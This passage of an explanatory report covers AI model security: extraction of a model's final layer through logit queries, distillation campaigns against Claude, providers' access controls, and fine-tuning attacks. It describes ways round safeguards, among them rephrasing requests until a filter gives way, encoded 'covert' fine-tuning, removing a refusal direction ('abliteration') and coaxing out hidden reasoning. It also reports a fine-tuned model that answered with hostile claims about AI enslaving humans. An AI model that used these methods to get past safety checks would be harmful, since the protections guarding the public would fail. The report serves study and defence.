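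(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h) = W · h

No provider that Carlini and colleagues knew of handed out complete lists of logits. OpenAI's interface did return the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose, for example to steer the model away from a word. An attacker could use the bias to push any token into the top five and compare it with a fixed reference token R:

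zᵢ − z_R = log pᵢ − log p_R − bias

The equation holds because turning logits into probabilities subtracts the same amount from both logarithms. Each query covers four tokens besides the reference, so the full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries.

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models, and confirmed that the widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
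|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers write that both attacks worked on all five models, but their table of results shows that they extracted the layer only from ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the others. Both extracted layers matched the real ones almost perfectly once the researchers corrected for G.

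GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers do not say exactly what each company changed. They propose several defences, including removing the logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing queries that both use the bias and ask for probabilities. Refusing those queries would make the attack about ten times more expensive. Hiding the probabilities while keeping the bias would not stop the attack, since the best method would then need 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the probabilities are visible.

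### Why the attack stops at one layer

The final layer is a small part of a language model. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it contains 131 million weights, or about 2% of the total. The share shrinks as models grow. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA has the same vocabulary and a width of 8,192, so its final layer makes up 0.4% of the total.

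The attack cannot go beyond the final layer because it requires a matrix multiplication to be the only step between the hidden vector and the logits. Earlier layers involve non-linear steps, so their outputs are not simple mixtures of a fixed set of lists, and counting independent responses does not reveal their weights. The attacker also has only versions of the hidden vectors scrambled by G⁻¹. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they saw "no obvious methodology" for going beyond a single layer, and that knowing the final layer had no immediate practical consequences. The attack does reveal the model's width, which a rival can use to roughly estimate its size.

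One proposal for making the result more exact relies on the fact that companies often store weights in 4 or 8 bits. Only one choice of G should then produce a matrix whose entries all fall on the few values allowed. Finding that choice is a type of problem that is very hard in general, though particular cases may be easier. Even complete success would recover only the final layer's exact weights.

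*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) extends the theory to a broader family of language models, including the hidden Markov models that engineers used for text and speech long before ChatGPT. It is a mathematical study rather than an attack on a commercial service. The advances by Liu's and Shen's teams in 2025 and 2026 concern small ReLU networks and don't remove the obstacles that tokens and attention present.

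### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation avoids these obstacles because it doesn't require the weights. The imitator trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The current disputes are about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. The article also reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and had got round its access restrictions.

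The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out in September, are much higher.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
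| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Anthropic also names SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no counts for either. It says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models and probably collected its customers' conversations.

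The totals are a poor measure of how much training material each company obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of some answers. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, showed customers Claude's replies as if they came from its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of them for training. In any comparison of the two models made through that service, the answers attributed to Kimi may have come from Claude.

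The companies particularly wanted the reasoning Claude writes before an answer, because a model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Anthropic had stopped sending customers the full reasoning and sent a coded reference to it instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn the reference back into text, and Anthropic says it has since strengthened its defences. A provider can withhold logits and reasoning with little effect on most customers, but it has to send them answers, so it also needs to control who receives those answers by checking identities and looking for suspicious patterns of use.

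All the figures in the table come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and although it claims high confidence in its attributions, outsiders can't check them. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which shows how hard it can be to assign traffic to one company.

The NSA, the FBI and the American cyber defence agency CISA have also warned that six firms based in China used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The warning makes the allegation harder to dismiss as one company's complaint, but it is not wholly independent support because Anthropic shares findings from its investigations with the authorities.

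Just Security, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that American companies are open to a charge of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on text scraped from the internet. That is a reasonable objection to the companies' indignation, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place or on the use of stolen credit cards and login details to carry them out.

### How much capability distillation transfers

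Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It says the gains can extend to subjects the exchanges barely touched, including biology and hacking. That is plausible because better reasoning helps with almost everything, but Anthropic's report includes no measurements. Just Security concedes that the benefit is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the capability and with how well the imitator uses the data. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, which only Alibaba can do for Qwen.

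The largest campaign, Alibaba's, gives some idea of what distillation can contribute. If each of its 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens of answers, the total would be 151 billion tokens. At the illustrative price of $25 per million tokens used earlier, they would cost about $3.8 million, very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. That many tokens is an enormous amount for fine-tuning, but only about 2% of the seven trillion used to train Alibaba's older Qwen2 models. A company therefore still needs the chips, data and skill to build a good student model before the teacher's answers are of much use. Distillation probably saves such a company much time and money in the last stages of training. A terrorist group with a few hundred thousand transcripts and no model of its own would gain far less.

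The lag between American and Chinese models is not enough alone to establish how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Just Security puts the average lag since 2023 at about seven months. One would expect a steady lag if Chinese companies were mainly imitating American models, since they can't distill a model before it exists. But one would expect a lag even without distillation, because the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end computing capacity for AI and China has about 14%.

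Providers can sometimes limit what an imitator learns. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. So a developer's protection against this kind of distillation depends partly on its competitors' safeguards.

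The student is not a copy of the teacher, however good it becomes. Biswas and colleagues explain that two networks can have different parameters even when their predictions agree. The data also carries too little information for an exact copy. At the maximum of about 17 bits per token, 151 billion tokens could carry at most about 320 GB, less than a tenth of the 3.6 TB that Brown and colleagues give for a model like GPT-4. Ordinary text carries much less than this maximum, because most of its tokens are easy to predict.

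The student is therefore likely to resemble its teacher most on the kinds of task the imitator asked about, and to depend on its own training elsewhere. It may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says Claude's do not transfer to models distilled from it. The classifiers remain on Anthropic's servers, and a student would learn Claude's refusals only if the imitator left them in the training data, which it has little reason to do. If a company then publishes the student's weights, as Moonshot does with Kimi, people Anthropic would have banned can use whatever the student learned from Claude.

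## Controlling who uses a hosted model

Customers can use a hosted model without having access to its weights, so the provider can control who uses it, how often and for what. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name and defined it as a controlled interaction that prevents users from causing harm with an AI system and from modifying or reproducing it to get around the restrictions. The paper compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms. Laboratories that make DNA to order work similarly, screening each order and keeping the synthesis machine themselves.

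The alternative to hosting a model is to publish it with the dangerous part left out, but Shevlane argues that this rarely works. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that produces its text, because its replies were often offensive. The published files couldn't produce replies on their own, but anyone who found substitute code online could use the full chatbot. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers can allow some uses, refuse others and change these rules later.

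### From a chat window to a download

An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own programs send questions to a model, thousands of them if necessary. It is one of several levels of access between a chat window and a download of the model.

| Form of access | What the user can do | Who holds the weights | What the provider can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ask questions by hand | Provider | Every exchange |
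| API | Ask in bulk and build products | Provider | Every exchange, though it may know little about the product's own users |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Change the model's behaviour with training examples | Provider | The training data, the new model and its use |
| Supervised research access | Run agreed tests, sometimes on the model's inner workings | Provider | Who does the research and which results leave |
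| Weights with a cloud partner | The same as an API, through the partner | Provider and partner | Whatever the contract and the partner's records allow |
| Weights on a customer's premises | Run the model on site | Customer | Licences and hardware locks, with little monitoring |
| Download | Anything | Anyone | A licence |

Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could study a model's inner workings without handling its weights. A researcher would write a program to analyse the model and send it to the developer, who would run it and return the results.

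The developer loses the most control when the weights move to the customer's own machines. It can issue a licence key that expires, but it can't watch what the customer does. Shevlane calls the effort to keep control "an uphill struggle".

### What each control can do

A customer meets the controls on a hosted model roughly in this order.

| Control | Protects the weights? | Limits imitation? | Prevents misuse? |
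|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Slightly, because a thief needs accounts to smuggle data out | Yes, by raising the price of each account | Partly, by deterring people who fear the police |
| Regional limits | No | Partly, but resellers get round them | Partly, with the same weakness |
| Tiers for vetted users | No | Little | Yes |
| Rate limits | Slightly, by slowing extraction and smuggling | Yes, if the provider can link accounts | Little, since one answer may be enough |
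| Classifiers | No | Sometimes, by withholding useful answers | Yes |
| Logging | No | Yes, by showing patterns | Yes, for campaigns spread over many requests |
| Detection of linked accounts | Slightly, for the same reason as identity checks | Yes | Partly |
| Suspension | No | Until the imitator opens another account | Until the user opens another account |

None of these stops an intruder who has broken into the servers. That depends on the staff controls and encryption described earlier.

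### Identity, country and vetting

The provider has to check users' identities because the model can't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A user who only claims to have permission to attack a network may therefore get help attacking it.

OpenAI's programme for security specialists, now part of a product called Daybreak, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By November, OpenAI's instructions required individual applicants to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and register two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key. Meeting these requirements did not guarantee approval. The key keeps out someone who has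 only a bought or stolen password. The identity check makes it harder for a banned user to get a second account, but it can't reveal what an applicant intends.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, citing national security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that proxy services resell access to the customers Anthropic turns away. The rule is therefore less effective against Chinese companies that want to distil Claude than against those that obey it.

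Providers also give vetted users functions they withhold from everyone else. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as two configurations of one model. Fable is on general sale, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos lacks some of these safeguards. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Mythos went first to the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure critical software. The 5.1 versions, released in September, also share identical weights. A thief who copied Fable's weights would therefore have Mythos too, because the difference between them is in the safeguards around the model.

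Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws and suggest patches. Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without direct access to Mythos. Shevlane described this kind of limited access in 2022, giving the example of a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions.

OpenAI was similarly careful with GPT-6 Astra, which under the right conditions can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. In September it limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government, and declined to name the others (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports the company's briefing). By 30 November OpenAI listed these tiers:

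| Tier | Who can apply | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

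Approved customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others. The setting that reduces refusals is also off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on for particular people or projects. This limits the damage if someone takes over the account of an employee who doesn't have the setting.

The two companies initially differed on how many people to admit. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was opening its cyber tools to anyone who could pass its checks. Vetting 40 organisations well is much easier than vetting thousands, but limiting access to 40 excludes most of the people who defend hospitals and water companies.

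### Limits, filters and records

A rate limit caps how much each account can use a model. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and really improves risky abilities, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document by the security blog ai.rud.is. At a limit of 100 exchanges a day, one account would need about 100 days to collect that many. But Anthropic found a proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which could collect them in a day if half its accounts asked one question each. Per-account limits therefore do little to prevent distillation unless the provider can tell which accounts belong together.

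Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company's classifiers block work such as malware development in real time. When the classifiers blocked a question to Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 could answer instead. Forrester reports that Anthropic told customers this happened in under 5% of sessions.

For Fable 5, Anthropic added a filter to make it harder to train imitators on Claude's output. During long tasks, Claude writes short notes between actions, and these would make good training material. A smaller model now rewrites notes of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases. Anthropic tested its defences by fine-tuning other models on Claude's transcripts. The gains in coding and hacking clearly shrank, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass, ai.rud.is reports.

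A determined user can also rephrase a request until it gets through. In one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each rephrasing had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual rate may differ. A provider that judges each request separately will miss a user who keeps trying, and it needs logs to detect the repeated attempts.

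A hacking campaign may consist of requests that each look innocent. Anthropic has also seen intruders use a customer's stolen account or key to attack that customer, and it caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time. It therefore keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, and customers can't opt out as they could with earlier models. Anthropic says it will delete the data afterwards and not train on it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. If an attacker spreads the work over several months, the early records will be deleted before the attack ends.

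To find linked accounts, a provider can look for shared payment details, shared network addresses or near-identical questions. Resellers make this harder by mixing imitators' questions with those of unrelated customers and spreading them across Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds. No single provider sees all of this traffic, so providers have a reason to share what they find. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's director told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

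The provider can suspend a bad account once it finds it, but Anthropic says that a new account replaced each one it banned in these networks. A ban therefore costs an imitator only the price of another account. A security company that lost its Daybreak approval would have to seek approval again with its name already on record.

Some evidence suggests that the combination of controls works against misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers hacking operations from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. But Fable was on sale for less than three of those nine months, and the company can report only what it detected.

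### The contractor incident

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were using its models without permission. A few contractors at companies that label training data had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a long code that a program sends with each request to prove it has access. The key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, with no classifiers to block dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

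The contractors did not get the weights, because an API key gives access only to a model's answers. The incident is therefore mildly reassuring about weight security, but not about misuse, since unauthorised people had access to one of the company's strongest models without an important safeguard. Anthropic learned of this from a tip and then reviewed the logs. In the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) thinks biological misuse is unlikely and worries more about distillation. Two weeks is ample time to collect 10,000 transcripts, though no public evidence shows that the contractors did so.

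SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from the same month that members of an online forum were using Mythos Preview. They gained access with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor, and found the model with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. This may be the same incident, although one account describes a software flaw and the other describes borrowed credentials.

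OpenAI's rules for GPT-6 Cyber would have made such a key less useful. An approved organisation has to list the network addresses it will send requests from, so a stolen key won't work from anywhere else. A dishonest contractor inside the approved network could still use it.

Anthropic's review of its contractors' platforms found that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had some 133 million exchanges with Claude while the biological classifiers were off. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the classifiers and the logging of anything they would have flagged. Many vendors had no screening that could have kept out even a low-skilled attacker.

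Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the saved conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence against a large misuse campaign but weaker evidence against a few careful questions, which the model could have missed. For nearly a year, Anthropic had checked ordinary customers' questions for biological weapons content while exempting people it had never vetted. The company said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about.

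### Fine-tuning through an API

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads a file of example questions and answers, and the provider trains a new version on its own machines. The customer can then query the new version by name, but never receives its weights.

Shevlane proposed in 2022 that the developer should vet each modification. One way is to check the training data. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it would screen customers' files with its moderation filter and a second check based on GPT-4. The developer can also test the fine-tuned model on harmful requests and hold it back if it answers too many.

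Screening training data is a weak safeguard on its own. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also fine-tuned the model on two ordinary public datasets of instructions and answers, and its rate of seriously harmful answers rose from around 5% to roughly a third. Those datasets contained nothing meant to weaken safety, so screening would not catch the problem, and the provider would have to test the fine-tuned model to find it.

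*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that also got past testing of the finished model. The researchers taught GPT-4 a code and then trained it on harmful material written in that code. The training files looked harmless, and the finished model still refused harmful requests in plain English, but it complied with 99% of the encoded ones. It also answered in code, which an ordinary classifier couldn't read.

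The provider also has to test a fine-tuned model on subjects outside the customer's training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selection of unrelated questions, the model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. A customer who fine-tunes a model on badly written software could conceivably cause similar behavior by accident.

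OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so these results don't show how well today's checks perform. They suggest that a provider should treat each fine-tuned version as a new model and keep monitoring it in use, which it can do because the weights are still on its servers. If a problem appears after a month, the provider can read the logs, switch the version off and refuse to train another, though it can't take back the answers the customer has already received.

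### What the controls cost

Cautious filters particularly affect security staff, because defending a network involves many of the same questions as attacking it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face had faced the same problem during the July attack. A vetted tier solves this for organisations that joined before they needed it, but a company in the middle of an attack can't wait for a provider to review its application.

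Compulsory records take away some of customers' privacy. Hospitals and banks often have legal reasons to avoid leaving data with a supplier, and Forrester warns that safety monitoring and possible government visibility are now closely linked. Shevlane thought that providers could monitor use in ways that preserve privacy. OpenAI partly does this by letting customers with a no-retention agreement use GPT-6 Cyber if they set up a separate system called Private Safety Processing. The case for keeping records for 30 days is strong for customers whose safeguards the provider has relaxed, but weaker for a hospital that uses Fable to summarise patient notes.

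Outside researchers depend on the company they want to study. In August 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how people use Claude. The pilot gave them evidence they could not otherwise get, but Anthropic chose the groups, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). A researcher with an open-weight model needs no permission and can publish the method for others to repeat.

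Regional limits prevent an honest Chinese laboratory from buying Claude, but the companies that distilled it on a huge scale got access through resellers. The limits probably make distillation slower and more expensive, but of all the controls they achieve the least relative to the number of people they exclude. Identity checks on large buyers would catch some of the same companies without excluding a whole country.

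Structured access also gives a few companies the power to decide who may use an important technology. OpenAI says that even a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee admission to Daybreak. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it, and that powerful organisations may gain most from free access anyway. He suggests that governments set the rules, or that an independent body host many developers' models and decide who can use which functions. This is a persuasive argument for public rules, but it does little to justify the present arrangement, in which the provider that profits from access largely decides who has it.

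Tighter controls may also lead some attackers to try stealing the weights instead. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic warns in its risk report that theft becomes more attractive by comparison as customer checks and defences against distillation improve. Groups that could never break into a data centre will be shut out, but a state that can no longer buy enough answers through resellers has more reason to try to steal the weights. A developer that restricts access to its model should therefore expect to spend more on guarding them.

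## What fine-tuning does to a copied model

Anyone who has a model's weights, whether stolen or downloaded, can fine-tune them in private as often as they like. They may want to remove the model's refusals or make it better at something, such as hacking. Researchers have removed refusals from dozens of models, often for a few dollars. Adding ability is much harder, and when OpenAI seriously tried it on one of its own models in 2025, the gains were modest.

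### How training changes the weights

Fine-tuning works by the same small corrections as pre-training. The software shows the model an example and calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the desired answer. It then works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

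new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a toy model has a single weight w and gives the desired word a probability p of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−w). At w = −3, p is about 5%. The gradient for this model is p − 1, or −0.95, so with a learning rate of 1 the weight moves to −2.05 and p rises to 11%. Three more steps raise p to 24%, 40% and 55%. A real model has billions of weights and a far smaller learning rate, but a few steps can still turn an unlikely answer into the usual one.

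Full fine-tuning changes every weight. The software has to store a gradient for each one, and usually two running averages as well, so training takes much more memory than using the model. Full fine-tuning of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took 1.2 TB of memory.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way to avoid most of this. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original grid of weights W alone and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

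h = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

Take a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. At rank 8, A turns the 4,096 numbers in x into eight, and B turns those eight back into 4,096. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count:

rank × (inputs + outputs) = 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

The full grid has 16.8 million weights, so LoRA trains 0.4% as many numbers. Because B starts at zero, the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

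However, BA can shift the layer's output in only eight directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task rarely needs more. On GPT-3, whose grids are up to 12,288 wide, a rank of one or two was enough. Training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and the file of trained numbers was 35 MB, a ten-thousandth of the size of the model. The holder can add BA to W permanently, which lets the altered model run as fast as the original, or send the small file to others who have the same weights.

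Fine-tuning with LoRA still requires holding the whole model in memory. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that a model of 70 billion parameters needs 70 to 80 GB with 8-bit weights and at least 35 GB with 4-bit weights.

### The cost beside pre-training

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a rule of thumb:

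operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For every token the model reads, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradients takes about four more operations per parameter. The table applies this rule to a model with 70 billion parameters. The last two columns are based on a hypothetical GPU that does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

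| | Tokens | Operations | GPU time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million hours | $8.8 million |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 hours | $6 |

Pre-training takes 1.5 million times as much computation as full fine-tuning. LoRA needs slightly less computation than full fine-tuning because it doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights. On GPT-3, LoRA processed 43.1 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 32.5 for full fine-tuning.

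The computation needed to fine-tune a mixture-of-experts model depends on the number of parameters active for each token, not the total. Mistral Large 4 has about 52 billion active parameters, so fine-tuning it on ten million tokens would take less computation than in the table, even though the model has 15 times as many parameters in total. For anyone holding a very large model, memory will become a limit long before the cost of computation does.

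### Why refusals come off so easily

A model learns chemistry in pre-training. Safety training comes later, uses far less data, and teaches the model to decline certain requests about chemistry. The developer doesn't want to erase the chemistry, because students and drug companies pay to use it. The knowledge therefore stays in the weights, and someone who wants to remove the refusals only has to change how the model responds to requests it could already answer.

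Studies of models' internal activity support this account. *Minionese* (2026) describes work from 2025 that found separate internal signals for "this request is harmful" and "refuse". When a jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal, the harm signal may remain, but the model no longer acts on it.

The early experiments on removing refusals date from 2023 and 2024. Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, as described under fine-tuning APIs, and the open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 forbidden requests and counted how many of its answers got the worst rating from GPT-4 on a five-point harm scale. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model with LoRA and counted refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) edited the weights without fine-tuning and measured how often models then complied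 with harmful requests.

| Study | Model | Cost | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Under $0.20 | Most harmful answers | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Not stated | Most harmful answers | 0.3% | 50.0% with ten examples, 80.3% with 50 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200 | Refusals | 95% | 0.6% |
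| Arditi and colleagues | Qwen 72B | About $5 | Compliance | 8.5% | 78.0% |
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama-2 70B | Under $5 | Compliance | 0% | 4.4%, or 62.9% without the system prompt |

The fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat took five gradient steps with ten examples. Meta had put a great deal of effort into that model's safety training, but Qi and colleagues concluded that such training makes "relatively surface-level changes".

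Fine-tuning on harmless data made Llama-2-7b-Chat less safe, as it had GPT-3.5 Turbo. An ordinary set of instructions and answers raised its rate of the most harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, call this a critical failure because most well-meaning developers probably don't know that it happens. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data is a partial remedy, which a provider can require but a thief has no reason to use. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples and 100 safe ones, the rate was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the safe examples.

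Lermen and colleagues' fine-tuned model refused 5 of 783 requests, while the original had refused 744. It also stopped refusing almost all requests about copyright, a subject absent from its fine-tuning data, so the training had weakened refusal in general. Refusal counts don't measure the quality of the answers, but the model's score on the MMLU exam went from 62% to 63%, so the training had at least not made it less capable.

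Arditi and colleagues looked for the cause of refusals inside 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction, a pattern across the thousands of numbers that pass between layers, that was strong when the model was about to refuse. The models complied when this pattern was suppressed and refused even harmless requests when it was added. For example, adding it made a small Google model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

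They then altered the weights so that no layer could produce the pattern. Like a LoRA update of rank one, this changes each grid in a single direction. The technique that hobbyists call abliteration is based on this edit. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before the edit and 79.8% after. But scores on a test of common misconceptions fell consistently, by 2.3 points for that model, perhaps because the test's questions are close to subjects that models learn to avoid.

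The edited Llama-2 70B complied only 4.4% of the time when it ran with Llama 2's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to the model before each conversation that includes explicit safety rules. Without those rules, it complied 62.9% of the time. The higher figure is the relevant one for a copied model, because anyone running their own copy can delete the rules.

Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that each has a distinct direction and that some components of refusal survive when one direction is removed. This offers developers little reassurance, because Arditi and colleagues' edit worked even though the theory behind it was too simple.

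Removing a model's safety training has also become faster and cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports doing this to Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and then in 30 minutes with a newer method. According to the paper, the same job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The result fits in a file of less than 100 MB, which anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can add to the model without repeating the work.

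### Newer measurements

All those models are old, and each study measured harm differently. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters through the same nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how compliant, detailed and convincing it was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

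All 21 models failed, with the worst attack on each scoring above 0.74, and 0.86 to 0.90 for the ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the 21 were versions that researchers had specially hardened (a defence covered in the next section), and they did little better. LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning, was almost as effective, averaging 0.81 across the models compared with 0.82.

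The limit on lost ability mattered. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it and looked only for the highest harm score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests but had lost much of its ability. Reports of "uncensored" models that include no measure of ability therefore deserve some suspicion.

In a few preliminary trials, larger models were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81, while Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter version 0.83. Part of the difference may arise because better models write more detailed and convincing answers, which is itself a concern.

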